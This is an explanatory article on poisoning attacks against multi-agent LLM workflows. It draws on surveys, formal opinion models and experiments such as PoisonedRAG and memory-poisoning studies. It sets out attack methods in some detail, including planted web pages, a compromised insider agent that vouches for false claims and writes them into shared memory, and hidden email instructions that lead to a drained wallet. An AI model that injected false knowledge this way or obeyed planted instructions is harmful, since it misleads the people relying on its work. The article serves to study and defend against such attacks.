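# Full-Process Poisoning: False Knowledge Injected Throughout an Agent Workflow

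## What full-process poisoning is

Full-process poisoning is the persistent, deliberate injection of false or biased information at several stages of AI agents' joint work, so that it gradually corrupts their shared knowledge and the decisions they base on it. *Security of Internet of Agents* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, May 2025), a survey of threats to networks of AI agents, introduced the term and described it in two sentences. The term does not seem to have caught on. Later experiments test parts of the idea, usually one pathway at a time, under names like memory poisoning or trajectory hijacking.

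### Agents, teams and what they read

A language-model agent is a program built around a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The model splits a task into steps, calls tools such as a search engine, reads the results and picks the next step. *Large Model Based Agents* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes four components of such an agent: interaction, planning, action and memory. In a team, several agents divide a task, often taking different roles, and pass text to one another.

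An agent gets much of its information from text that other people wrote. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the agent fetches documents from a company database or the open web, and the system places passages from them in the model's input. According to *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a "deep research" agent performs tens to hundreds of retrievals in one session, then writes a long report with citations.

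In multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, then read each other's answers and revise their own over a few rounds, in the hope of catching each other's mistakes. Shared memory is a store that several agents read from and that their work updates. Ahn and Chang (2026), in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, combine the two in a simple set-up. Three agents debate for two rounds, and the system saves the record of the debate if the team got the answer right. Before the next task, every agent receives the three saved records most similar to the new question. Nobody retrains the model, and the team does better only because it receives better text, so anyone who can influence that text can influence the team.

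### Six stages and one supplier

A manufacturer might want to know whether a small valve maker is reliable enough for a two-year contract. It could give the question to four agents: a planner, a searcher, an analyst and a reviewer.

In *planning*, the planner splits the question into whether the valve maker is solvent, whether it delivers on time, and whether its valves have the right safety certificates. In *retrieval*, the searcher collects passages from company filings, trade press, customer reviews and the manufacturer's own notes. In *discussion*, the analyst forms a view and debates it with the other agents. If the evidence on delivery looks thin, the planner may send the searcher out again. In *checking*, the reviewer compares the draft with its sources and either approves it or sends it back. In *write-back*, the system stores the approved findings in shared memory, perhaps with a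 lesson about which sources were useful. In *reuse*, the purchasing department asks about the same firm's pumps the next week, and the agents start from the stored record.

Luo and colleagues divide the process differently, using four stages for research agents (retrieval, planning, evidence integration and report generation). They separate retrieval from evidence integration because fetching a bad document and believing it are different failures. The supplier case has the same separation, since the searcher fetches documents while the analyst and the reviewer decide what to believe. Luo and colleagues have no separate stages for write-back and reuse, but they point out that a published report can become source material for the next round of research.

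The stages also don't run in a simple sequence. Search results shape later planning, and in the recursive research agents that *FORGE* (2026) models, each partial report feeds into a new cycle of planning and retrieval.

### The definition and where it comes from

Wang and colleagues define full-process poisoning as "the persistent and strategic injection of manipulated knowledge throughout the agent collaboration workflow". They say the information may be biased, false or misleading, may enter at multiple stages, and progressively corrupts the shared knowledge base until decisions suffer. They contrast this with "isolated poisoning attacks", so full-process poisoning is distinguished by injections spread across the workflow.

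The definition sets no minimum number of stages and doesn't specify what access the attacker has. It also leaves open whether the injections have to fit together, or whether two unconnected attackers who happen to hit the same team would count. The word "strategic" suggests a single plan. This stricter reading, in which one attacker chooses the stages on purpose, is more useful because otherwise any badly polluted workflow would qualify.

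The survey defines full-process poisoning in its section on trust between agents, which lists seven threats, then defences, then two open challenges. Full-process poisoning is one of the challenges. The other is "threat cascade", in which a hallucination or an attack corrupts one agent's output, and agents further along take it as input and amplify it. The survey gives no formal model or test for either. Ordinary knowledge poisoning, where compromised agents slip false material into a shared knowledge base, is one of the seven threats. The survey illustrates it with a published attack (PoisonedRAG, which plants a small number of texts in a retrieval database) and suggests a defence. Full-process poisoning has no row in the table that matches threats to defences. Wang and colleagues published the survey in the *IEEE Open Journal of the Computer Society* the same year, but it presents full-process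 poisoning as a concern, not a finding.

Three of the four authors had already described a similar attack in an earlier survey (Wang and colleagues, first posted in 2024 and later revised). Its entry on "agent poisoning" covers malicious insiders who compromise the outcome of a joint task. An insider is an agent in the team that is itself malicious or under an attacker's influence. In one form of the attack, a chain of poisoned instructions gradually degrades the final output as the agents interact. For example, one poisoned agent in a team that gives weight-loss advice misleads the rest. The survey treats agent poisoning separately from RAG poisoning. The earlier idea already included gradual degradation, and the 2025 entry extends the injection to multiple stages of the workflow.

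### One false page, then three entry points

Suppose that the valve maker delivered a third of its orders late last year and would rather the manufacturer did not find out.

In the simplest attack, the attacker puts up one web page with a false delivery record. This is single-point poisoning, in which the attacker uses one entry point (a place where outside content can get into the workflow) at one stage. For the attack to work, the planner has to include a question about delivery, the searcher has to find the page, the analyst has to give it more weight than the complaints in the trade press, and the reviewer has to approve it. If all of that happens, the system writes the false record back to shared memory, and the agents reuse it the next week when they look into the pumps.

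By then the page itself hardly matters, because the agents have a finding that their own team approved. The stored version may also have lost its provenance, the record of where the information came from and what has happened to it since. Ahn and Chang make a similar point about messages. During a discussion, the other agents can question a misleading claim because they can see which agent made it. Once the claim is stored in the record of a successful task, it looks like the team's own experience.

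Suppose the valve maker can interfere with more of the workflow. It publishes the page as before, but it also has an accomplice who controls the analyst. During the discussion, the analyst vouches for the delivery record as though it had learned of it from another source. After the reviewer has finished, the accomplice adds an entry to shared memory that marks the delivery question as settled. False content has now entered at retrieval, discussion and write-back.

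The added message makes the page more believable, because a reviewer who doubts the page finds that a colleague agrees with it. This is false corroboration, where planted sources or messages match one another and so look like independent support. The added memory entry is a backup. If the reviewer removes the delivery claim from this week's report, the entry is still there next week. However, the attacker now needs access to three places instead of one, and somebody could notice the tampering at any of them. The extra injections are also unnecessary if the page alone would have fooled everyone.

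This second run can be confused with two similar patterns. One is a single injection whose effects spread, as with the lone web page, which had touched five of the six stages by the end although the attacker acted only once. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives a constructed example. A help-desk agent investigating a login failure for a user called Bob reads a log entry from an outside address, which contains the false claim that Bob is a verified administrator. The agent changes its plan, gives Bob administrator rights, and records in persistent memory that he has them. A later session trusts Bob because of that record. The attacker's one log entry has corrupted the agent's plan, action and memory. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning through agent memory, reports a measured trace of the same kind, in which an instruction from a planted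 email entered the agent's memory in the first session and the same block of memory was still among its inputs just before session 20.

Repeating a false record does not by itself spread an attack across stages. If the valve maker put up ten pages with the false record instead of one, the searcher would be more likely to find one of them, and the analyst might take the ten for a consensus. But all ten still come in at retrieval, so a team that distrusts unfamiliar websites, or that asks the valve maker's customers directly, can deal with them all at once. Coordination among the pages does not change this. Breadcrumbing, an attack described by Luo and colleagues, is persistent and strategic but works at one stage. The attacker appends one controlled entry to the results of every query and makes the entries support one another over a whole research session.

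An attack is full-process poisoning only if it injects false knowledge at different stages and the injections are chosen to work together. Some real designs come close to this, such as Ahn and Chang's. Their insider plants a false claim in the discussion of an early task while helping the team get that task right, so that the system stores the record. When the record comes back in a later task, the insider urges the others to apply it. The insider therefore acts at least twice, and the attack runs through write-back and reuse. This is closer to full-process poisoning than a lone web page is, but the attack still uses only one kind of entry point, the insider's own messages in discussion.

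*Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) raises the possibility of a feedback loop in which an infected agent keeps writing poisoned entries into a shared knowledge base as it works. This case is harder to classify because the attacker may have acted only once, while the knowledge base repeatedly receives false content from an agent with insider access and no malicious intent. Whether this is one injection or many depends on what the attacker planned. If the attacker designed the first text to make the agent rewrite it, the repeated entries are part of the attack. If the agent merely treated a false claim as true and kept citing it, the effects of one injection are spreading.

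### Hallucination cascades, prompt injection and the kill chain

False claims can take over a team with no attacker anywhere. A hallucination is a fluent statement that a model produces without support and that turns out to be wrong, and a hallucination cascade begins when other agents take it up. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, models the take-up as a matter of probability. The chance that one agent adopts a neighbour's claim is

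P = σ(β₁c − β₂D + β₃S),

where c is the neighbour's confidence, D is how far the two agents disagree in meaning, S is the neighbour's structural influence in the network, the β terms are weights, and σ is the S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. A confident agent in a central position can therefore pass on a claim even to agents that half disagree with it. In Jamshidi's test, six agents of different kinds worked on 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. Without a defence, the effective reproduction number was 1.08. The measure comes from epidemiology, and a value above 1 means that the spread sustains itself, so this was a slow burn and not an explosion.

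That formula does not depend on whether the first agent was lying. A planted claim and an honest mistake can look the same from inside the team as they spread, so we can also learn something about poisoning from studying cascades. They differ after a correction. If the reviewer deletes a hallucinated delivery figure, it may well not come back, but an attacker can reinsert a planted one or may already have put it somewhere else.

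Prompt injection is the other closely related concept, and people confuse it with poisoning more often. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* defines both formally. In prompt injection, the attacker adds an embedded instruction δ to an ordinary input x, so that the agent receives x′ = x ∥ δ. The attack works if the agent's behaviour changes and includes at least one unauthorised tool call. In RAG poisoning, several agents share a knowledge base K, and the attacker adds an entry k* with false content and a crafted embedding (the list of numbers that a search system uses to match texts by meaning). The attack works if an agent retrieves the entry when it looks up the target question q*, so that Retrieve(K ∪ {k*}, q*) contains k*, and the entry corrupts the agent's decision.

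By definition, poisoning does not require a forbidden tool call. In the supplier case, the searcher is allowed to search, the reviewer to review and the system to store findings, all as the manufacturer intended, yet the contract still goes to a firm that delivers late. The false delivery record makes a claim but contains no instruction. One family of defences works by separating instructions from data, and Luo and colleagues judge those defences ineffective against manipulation that carries no instructions. An attacker who works at several stages could also use false claims at one and instructions at another. The planted email in *MemoryDojo*, for example, carried an instruction.

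*The Agentic Kill Chain*, a 2026 conference paper by Piccardo, Italiano and Martino, also follows an attack through the phases of an agent's work. It assigns a phase of attack to each part of the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop, a model of decision-making in combat. The attacker first contaminates what the agent observes, then corrupts its reasoning, then uses its standing with other agents to reach them, and finally causes an irreversible action. In the paper's example, a travel assistant reads what looks like a booking email, but hidden instructions in it give the assistant a false goal. The assistant then passes harmless-looking fragments of a request to a finance agent, which leads to a cryptocurrency wallet being drained. The paper calls this a forensic trace analysis that validates the framework, but that claim is too strong because the scenario is invented. The example also involves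 only one injection, and the kill chain describes how its effects spread, whereas in full-process poisoning the attacker keeps injecting false knowledge as the agent works.

### Kinds of evidence, and what each can show

Surveys and invented scenarios, like the two just described, show that an attack path is conceivable, but not how often an attack would reach the end of it. Mathematical models go further by showing what must follow if agents adopt claims in a certain way, but the results are only as reliable as that assumption.

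Most of the reliable figures come from laboratory attacks, and the usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that produce the result the attacker wanted. The rate depends on which attempts are counted. One test by Ahn and Chang used 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice problems. The team of agents got 83 right with no attack, and Ahn and Chang counted successes only among those 83, because the agents got the other 17 wrong even without an attack. Under their simpler memory design, the ASR was 32.5%, or 27 questions out of 83.

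They also broke that figure down by stage. A poisoned record got into memory in 98.8% of cases. Where it did, the system retrieved a poisoned record for the target question 86.6% of the time, and where that happened, the team gave the attacker's answer 38.0% of the time. The three rates multiply to 32.5%. Storage was therefore hardly an obstacle in this test, and most of the resistance came from agents that saw the false claim and did not follow it. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same split into writing, retrieval and use, and treats successful retrieval as a diagnostic measure, not as a successful attack. A study that reports only how often the planted text reached the agent does not show how often the attack succeeded.

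Comparing rates between studies is riskier still. Luo and colleagues sort attackers by what they can do, from publishing their own page, through editing someone else's popular page, to inserting entries directly into search results. An experimenter who inserts entries directly skips the problem of getting found, so the resulting rate will not apply to an attacker who has only a website. What the attacker knows also matters. In Ahn and Chang's main test, the attacker knows the target question and the order of tasks beforehand, which few real attackers would.

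The test setting also matters. Luo and colleagues distinguish between tests on the live web, sandbox tests (where the experimenter inserts controlled content into real search results), and tests on an offline or simulated collection of documents. A closed collection makes an experiment repeatable, but it leaves out the competing pages and changing rankings that a real attacker would have to overcome. Of the 34 studies of research and search agents they coded, none tested poisoning from start to finish on a commercial product, and only 26.5% dealt with the planning stage.

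A high success rate for full-process poisoning shows little without a fair comparison. False content at three stages may beat false content at one simply because there is three times as much of it. A proper test would keep the amount constant, inserting all of it at retrieval in one condition and dividing it among retrieval, discussion and write-back in another. It would also test each entry point alone. Partial comparisons already help. Ahn and Chang have an insider state a false claim directly to the team in one condition and let the claim come back from memory in another, which separates the effect of the claim from the effect of its apparent source.

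Observations of deployed systems have the opposite strengths. They show what attackers or careless publishers do outside a laboratory, with real rankings and products. They seldom give a success rate, because nobody counts the attempts that failed without a trace, and intent is often unclear, since a false page may be an attack, a joke or an error. Tests of defences depend heavily on the attacker in the test. A filter that stops every planted page in an experiment may still fail against an attacker who knows about it and writes different pages or uses the discussion instead. Such a test also has to report how the team does on clean tasks, since a reviewer could block all poisoning by rejecting everything.

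## Theory: one injection and repeated injection

Repeating a lie takes effort and raises the attacker's risk of getting caught, so it must have some advantage over telling the lie once. Simple models from older fields, including the mathematics of opinion, the design of fault-tolerant computers and the philosophy of science, help explain that advantage, though none were built for language-model agents. The worked examples are illustrations with weights chosen for easy arithmetic, not measurements of language models.

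### Averaging beliefs

In 1974 the American statistician Morris DeGroot described a simple way for a group to reach agreement. Each member's opinion is a number. In every round, each member replaces its number with a weighted average of everyone's numbers, its own included. In symbols,

x(t+1) = W x(t),

where x(t) lists the opinions in round t, and each row of W holds the weights that one member gives to the whole group. The weights in a row add up to 1.

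Suppose three agents each give weight 1/3 to every agent, including themselves. Each agent's number is its belief in a false claim, such as one about the valve maker's delivery record, from 0 for no belief to 1 for full belief. One agent, the insider, starts at 1, and the two benign agents start at 0. If the insider then averages like the rest, everyone is at (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3 after one round and stays there. The damage is permanent but limited, and in a team of ten it would be only 1/10.

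Now suppose that the insider ignores the others and repeats 1 in every round. If b is the belief of each benign agent, then

b(t+1) = (1 + 2b(t))/3,

which gives 1/3, 5/9, 19/27 and so on towards 1. The distance from full belief shrinks by a third each round, so b(t) = 1 − (2/3)^t, or about 0.98 after ten rounds. The first round is the same in both cases, and everything after it comes from the repetition.

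The result doesn't depend on these particular weights. *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent* (Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson, 2019) gives conditions under which a single agent that never changes its opinion eventually brings all the others to that opinion. The same outcome holds in a version where each agent's opinion is a random yes or no instead of a fixed number.

A larger team slows the process without changing where it ends. With ten agents, the distance shrinks by only a tenth each round, and the benign agents pass 1/2 in the seventh round instead of the second, as in a team of three. The delay matters because agent debates are short. After two rounds, the length of debates in Ahn and Chang's experiments, the benign agents would be at 0.56 in a team of three and 0.19 in a team of ten. The insider also doesn't have to keep repeating 1 forever. If it does so for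 two rounds in the team of three and then starts averaging, everyone still ends up at 19/27, or about 0.70.

Jackson and Golub (2020), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, show when averaging can lead a large society to the truth. If each member starts with an independent, noisy signal about the truth, averaging can cancel out the noise. Everyone's opinion converges to the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential member vanishes as the society grows. An insider that never changes its opinion breaks this condition in a society of any size, because in the long run it has all the influence.

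The insider in this example is persistent but acts only during discussion. DeGroot's model therefore gives a reason to repeat a claim, but not yet a reason to spread it across several workflow stages.

### Anchoring to evidence

Real agents usually have something to go on besides each other's opinions. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen extended DeGroot's model so that each member keeps some attachment to the opinion it started with:

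xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − θᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ(t) + θᵢxᵢ(0).

Here θᵢ is the member's stubbornness, from 0 (it only averages opinions, as in DeGroot's model) to 1 (it never changes its opinion). For an agent team, we can treat the starting opinion as the agent's private evidence, such as the documents it retrieved before the discussion.

Give the two benign agents θ = 1/2, so that half of their weight is on their evidence and half on the discussion. If the evidence has the value e and the insider keeps repeating 1, then

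b(t+1) = ½ · (1 + 2b(t))/3 + ½e.

To find where this settles, set b(t+1) and b(t) to the same value b. Multiplying by 6 gives 6b = 1 + 2b + 3e, so

b = (1 + 3e)/4.

With sound evidence (e = 0), the benign agents' beliefs settle at 0.25, and more repetition by the insider does not move them further. If the evidence is half poisoned (e = 0.5), they settle at 0.625. The table shows each benign agent's belief in each round.

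| Round | Insider states the claim once | Insider repeats it | Insider repeats it, sound evidence | Insider repeats it, half-poisoned evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.583 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.556 | 0.222 | 0.611 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.704 | 0.241 | 0.620 |
| 10 | 0.333 | 0.983 | 0.250 | 0.625 |

The attacker therefore has a reason to attack during both retrieval and discussion. Once the benign agents have sound evidence, repeating the injection during discussion soon stops helping, and the attacker does better by targeting the evidence, which enters at retrieval.

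*Intransigence or compromise* (2026) gives a general solution in which final opinions are weighted averages of the starting ones, provided that every member is somewhat stubborn and can influence every other member, directly or through others. In the three-agent case, each benign agent's final belief is 1/4 the insider's claim, 5/8 its own evidence and 1/8 its colleague's evidence. If the attacker half poisons the evidence of only one benign agent, that agent settles at about 0.56 and the other at 0.31. The poison spreads only weakly between them through discussion.

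Anchoring protects the agents only while their anchors stay fixed. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) includes a version for a series of discussions, where each member starts the next discussion with the opinion it held at the end of the last one. This reasonably describes write-back and reuse in a team whose only evidence on a new task is what it stored after the previous one. With the same weights as before and the insider always present, the benign agents finish the first discussion at 0.25. Starting the second from that anchor, they finish at (1 + 3 × 0.25)/4 = 0.4375. They reach 0.58 after the third and 0.68 after the fourth, then gradually approach 1.

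If the insider leaves after the first discussion, and a benign agent that reads the same stored opinion takes its place, belief in the false claim stays at 0.25. New evidence also limits how far belief rises. If half of each anchor is the stored opinion and the other half is sound new evidence, then b = (1 + 3b/2)/4, and the benign agents never get past 0.4. At least in this model, a team that looks things up afresh for every task is much harder to mislead gradually than one that trusts its own notes.

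### A benchmark for two injections

Experiments usually report how often an attack worked, not how far it moved a belief. Suppose that one injection succeeds with probability p when used alone, and another with probability q. If the two have independent chances and neither affects the other, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

With p = 0.3 and q = 0.2, this comes to 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. A combined attack that succeeds 44% of the time is no better than two separate attempts. If it succeeds 60% of the time, the injections probably reinforce each other, perhaps through false corroboration. If it succeeds only 35% of the time, they overlap or interfere with each other, for instance because the second injection makes a reviewer suspicious of both.

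A result can also fall below the benchmark because some questions are more vulnerable than others, even if the injections don't interfere with each other. Suppose both injections always fail on half of the questions in a test, and succeed 60% and 40% of the time on the other half. Their average success rates are still 0.3 and 0.2. On the vulnerable half, two independent attempts would succeed 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 76% of the time, so the overall rate is 38%. An experimenter can avoid this problem by comparing the attacks question by question. Small samples can also distort the result. With 100 attempts and a true rate of 44%, chance alone can move it by ten points either way.

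The benchmark also applies only when each injection could succeed on its own. When an attack has to get through every step, as in Ahn and Chang's memory test, its probability of success is the product of the probabilities at each step.

The beliefs in the anchoring example happen to fit the same formula. The insider alone moves the benign agents to 0.25. With no insider and all three agents holding the half-poisoned evidence, they settle at 0.5. Together the two injections give 1 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, exactly as if they were independent. But the same two injections can look complementary or redundant, depending on how strongly the team must believe the delivery record before it signs the contract. If the threshold is 0.6, each injection alone always fails and the two together always succeed. If it is 0.4, the poisoned evidence is enough and the insider adds nothing.

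### Voting and shared sources

Many teams settle disagreements by majority vote, which works well against scattered errors. Suppose that a false page misleads each of three agents with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.189 + 0.027 = 0.216.

The vote cuts the error rate from 30% to 21.6%. Five agents would bring it down to about 16%, and eleven to about 8%.

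Now suppose that all three agents read the same record, which again has a 0.3 probability of misleading them all and otherwise misleads none. The majority is wrong 30% of the time, and adding agents doesn't help because every vote relies on the same evidence. If the agents err independently but are each more likely to be wrong than right, voting raises the error rate. For example, if each is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 64.8% of the time.

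One record that every agent reads can defeat a vote without an insider or a second injection, which is a point in favour of single-point poisoning. Shared memory is an obvious place for such a record. The attacker needs more entry points mainly when the agents actually use different sources.

### Agreement when some members lie

Engineers met the problem of lying insiders decades ago, in computers that have to keep working when some of their parts fail. Lamport, Shostak and Pease described it as a military problem in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). A commanding general sends an order to his lieutenants, and some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. They set two conditions:

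1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sends.

Coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals when messages are "oral", meaning that the sender fully controls their contents. One traitor therefore requires a group of four, and two require a group of seven.

The case of three generals shows why. Suppose the first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, while the second lieutenant reports hearing "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander sent them different orders. The first lieutenant can't tell which, and since he must obey a loyal commander, he has to attack. By the same reasoning, a second lieutenant who hears "retreat" from the commander has to retreat, so a treacherous commander can make two loyal lieutenants do opposite things. Adding a fourth general solves the problem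 because each lieutenant can then compare three versions of the order and follow the majority.

If the generals can sign their messages so that nobody can forge or alter them, the problem can be solved for any number of traitors. The other generals can detect a commander who sends two different orders, since both carry his signature.

An agreement protocol of this kind stops an insider from telling the analyst one thing and the reviewer another, but the insider can still tell everyone the same lie. When Lamport and colleagues apply the result to real machines, they point out that a solution guarantees only that all working processors use the same input value, which may be meaningless if the input device is faulty. They recommend several separate input devices for anything important, such as redundant radars in a missile defence system.

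In an agent team, the searcher may be loyal in the protocol's sense and still pass on a false delivery record that it found on the web. Signatures would only prove that the searcher sent it. Lamport and colleagues also want to keep a few traitors from causing a bad plan, but they don't define a bad plan. They argue that under a majority vote a few traitors can tip the decision only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, and that neither choice could then count as bad. That may be fair for a choice between attacking and retreating, but a closely split team can still get a factual question wrong. Some newer defences certify a team's answer against a limited number of bad inputs, which is a different guarantee from agreement.

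### Misleading people with real results

An attacker may not need to lie. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models the tobacco industry's campaign against the evidence that smoking causes cancer. As part of that campaign, the industry looked for independent research that happened to favour it and publicised that research as widely as possible.

In their model, a group of scientists compares two actions. Action A is known to succeed half the time. Action B succeeds slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists don't know that. In each round, every scientist who favours B tries it a fixed number of times, shares the result with colleagues, and updates by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence). Policy makers start out sceptical of B. They do no research themselves, but they update in the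 same way on results from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees all the results and passes on to the policy makers only those that make B look worse than A.

The propagandist has many misleading results to choose from, even when no scientist makes a mistake. If B succeeds 55% of the time and a scientist tries it ten times, there is about a 26% chance of fewer than five successes. Twenty scientists who all test B will therefore produce about five such results every round. In many of the simulations, the scientists became almost certain of the truth while the policy makers became almost certain of the falsehood.

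Weatherall and colleagues describe this as a tug of war, with scientists pulling the policy makers' belief up on average and the propagandist pulling it down. When the propagandist pulls harder, a long scientific debate makes things worse, because every round supplies more misleading results. The policy makers do better if they listen to more scientists, if B is clearly better than A, or if each study is large. At a 55% success rate, about 13% of studies with 100 trials would point the wrong way, compared with fewer than 0.1% of studies with 1,000. If the total number of scientists grows but the policy makers still listen to the same number, the extra scientists may mostly give the propagandist more material.

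The effect partly depends on counting the same evidence twice, since a policy maker may hear of a result from a scientist and again from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed this double-counting, the propagandist had less influence, particularly on policy makers who listened to many scientists, but the overall pattern remained. An agent team could also reduce double-counting if it tracked provenance well enough to recognise the same study in two places. That would fix only part of the problem, because the results would still be a biased selection even if each were counted once.

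They also tried a propagandist who runs honest experiments but publishes only the convenient results. The propagandist's best strategy was to split the work into the smallest possible studies. With 1,000 trials, the propagandist could run 1,000 studies of one trial each and report only the failures, so B would appear never to work.

For the valve maker, selective sharing would mean sending the manufacturer every genuine receipt for on-time orders each week and none for late ones. A reviewer who checked each receipt would find nothing wrong. This fits the "biased" part of the definition of full-process poisoning and is persistent, although all of it enters at retrieval. The model is limited in that its policy makers never suspect the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that people could adjust for filtered evidence, but they also cite earlier work by O'Connor and Weatherall in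 which some sensible-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources led to lasting polarisation.

### An earlier case from machine learning

*Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) directly compares one-shot and gradual poisoning, though in image classifiers that keep training on a stream of new data rather than in teams of agents. An ordinary attacker makes each poisoned batch as harmful as possible, so accuracy falls gradually and an operator who watches it can step in. The paper's attacker instead starts with an "accumulative phase" that leaves accuracy almost unchanged but makes the model fragile. A later trigger batch then does the damage in a single step.

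The mechanism is easiest to see in the approximate effect of one training step on the model's error:

new error ≈ old error − β · (g_test · g_batch).

Here β is the step size, g_test is the gradient of the error on test data, and g_batch is the gradient on the new batch. A gradient gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, and training moves the other way. Normally the two gradients point in roughly similar directions, so their product is positive and the step reduces the test error. The accumulative phase moves the model to a state where they point in opposite directions, so training on the trigger batch increases the test error.

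In the main comparison, one poisoned batch lowered accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%. After 1,000 steps of inconspicuous preparation, one clean batch lowered it from 82.09% to 27.66%.

That gap comes from a setting that favoured the attacker. The experiment simulated federated learning, where many devices send updates to a shared model, and the attacker could alter those updates directly. When Pang and colleagues allowed the attacker only to make small changes to the training images, accuracy fell by at most about 12 points at the trigger, compared with about 3 for a single poisoned batch without preparation. The system in the main comparison also capped the size of each update. Without the cap, one heavily magnified poisoned batch cut accuracy to 10.18% without any preparation, about the same as guessing among ten classes. Gradual poisoning was therefore most useful where a defence limited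 how much harm one step could do. The main comparison was also between 1,000 poisoned steps and one, so it doesn't separate the benefit of good timing from that of much more poisoning.

The attacker injected data repeatedly and also adjusted it to the model's current state. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023), a follow-up on detecting the attack, identifies this ability to interact with training as the main difference from ordinary poisoning. An attacker who plants web pages and waits cannot do this. An insider who reads the team's discussion comes closer, but changes what the agents read and not the models themselves.

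### Language, argument and fact-checking

All of these models leave out most of what agents do when they work together. In the averaging models, a belief is a single number and the weights never change. Real agents exchange text, and a claim with an order number and a date may persuade them when a bare assertion would not. An insider that repeats the same sentence for five rounds might gradually persuade the others, as the formula implies, or might look suspicious and lose its influence. Researchers have fitted models of this kind to groups of language-model agents to see how well averaging describes their behavior.

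Averaging also leaves out the effect of argument. The average of several beliefs is never higher than the highest or lower than the lowest, so if three agents each half believe the delivery record, averaging leaves them all half believing it. In a real discussion, they might work out together that the record is false, because one has noticed that it covers a month when the factory was closed and another knows that the valve maker changed its name that year.

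The theory also leaves out checking. The benign agents in the anchoring example never look for new evidence during the discussion, and the policy makers in the propaganda model never ask to see the results that the propagandist held back. But a reviewer in an agent team can call the valve maker's customers or search for the original shipping data. If it reaches an honest source, one check may undo the effect of any number of repetitions. If it searches the web and finds another page that the valve maker planted, the check makes the false record look more reliable.

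## Experiments on single stages and combined attacks

Most poisoning experiments give the attacker a single entry point. They show that one false source can be enough to mislead an agent, although the success rate depends heavily on what else the agent can read about the same question. Few experiments put an attacker's content in more than one place, and those closest to full-process poisoning plant hidden triggers instead of false beliefs.

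### Getting found and getting believed

Most later work on poisoned retrieval starts from *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which sets out two conditions for a planted text. The retrieval condition requires the search system to pick the text as one of the few passages it gives to the model. The generation condition requires the model to give the attacker's answer when it reads that text. The two can conflict, since a text that only repeats the question is easy to find but contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts, one to match the question and one to support the false answer.

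The experiments used three standard question sets, with databases of 2.7 million to 8.8 million passages. For each of 100 questions per set, GPT-4 generated a wrong answer, and the attacker added five supporting texts to the database. In the main ("black-box") version, the attacker knew the exact question but could not see the database or query the search system or the model. The system retrieved five passages per question and gave them to PaLM 2, a Google model of the time.

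The model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions in Natural Questions (NQ), 99% in HotpotQA and 91% in MS-MARCO. These rates cover all 100 questions in each set, including those the system got wrong without an attack (30% in NQ). Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply. This slightly inflated some figures, because GPT-4 occasionally wrote that the claim held only "in an alternate universe". When they read the NQ replies themselves, GPT-4's rate dropped from 97% to 92%.

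The planted texts were easily retrieved. They made up 96%, 100% and 89% of the retrieved passages in the three sets, so the model usually received almost nothing else. But retrieval alone was not enough for the attack to succeed. On NQ, texts that only matched the question filled all five retrieval places and succeeded 3% of the time, while texts with only the false supporting passage filled about half of the places and succeeded 69% of the time.

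Zou and colleagues also controlled how many of the five retrieved passages were false, which allows a rough test of false corroboration. The table compares their black-box results with the rates expected if each planted text had an independent chance of success equal to the one-text rate.

| False texts among the five | NQ, measured | NQ, if independent | HotpotQA, measured | HotpotQA, if independent | MS-MARCO, measured | MS-MARCO, if independent |
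|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | – | 54% | – | 44% | – |
| 2 | 76% | 73% | 64% | 79% | 65% | 69% |
| 3 | 84% | 86% | 78% | 90% | 84% | 82% |
| 4 | 90% | 93% | 88% | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 100% | 98% | 99% | 94% |

False texts that agreed with one another succeeded about as often as separate attempts would have, and on HotpotQA they did worse until no real passage was left. In a second version, where the attacker knew how the search system worked, the success rates were also never more than about five points above those expected from separate attempts. There is therefore little sign that agreement made the false texts more persuasive. The comparison is rough because each extra false text also pushed out a real passage, which could have helped the attacker even if the agreement had no effect on the model.

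The attack succeeded less often against an agent that alternated between reasoning and searching, with rates of 72%, 58% and 52% on the three sets. Such an agent writes its own search queries, so planted texts designed to match the original question may match those queries less closely.

### Adding correct sources

The success rates above 90% are now mostly out of date. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 attacks and 7 defences under common conditions, with GPT-4o-mini as the default model and 100 target questions for each type of attack. They chose questions for which the system did not already give the attacker's answer. Black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of the NQ questions, compared with the 97% originally reported. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the choice of model.

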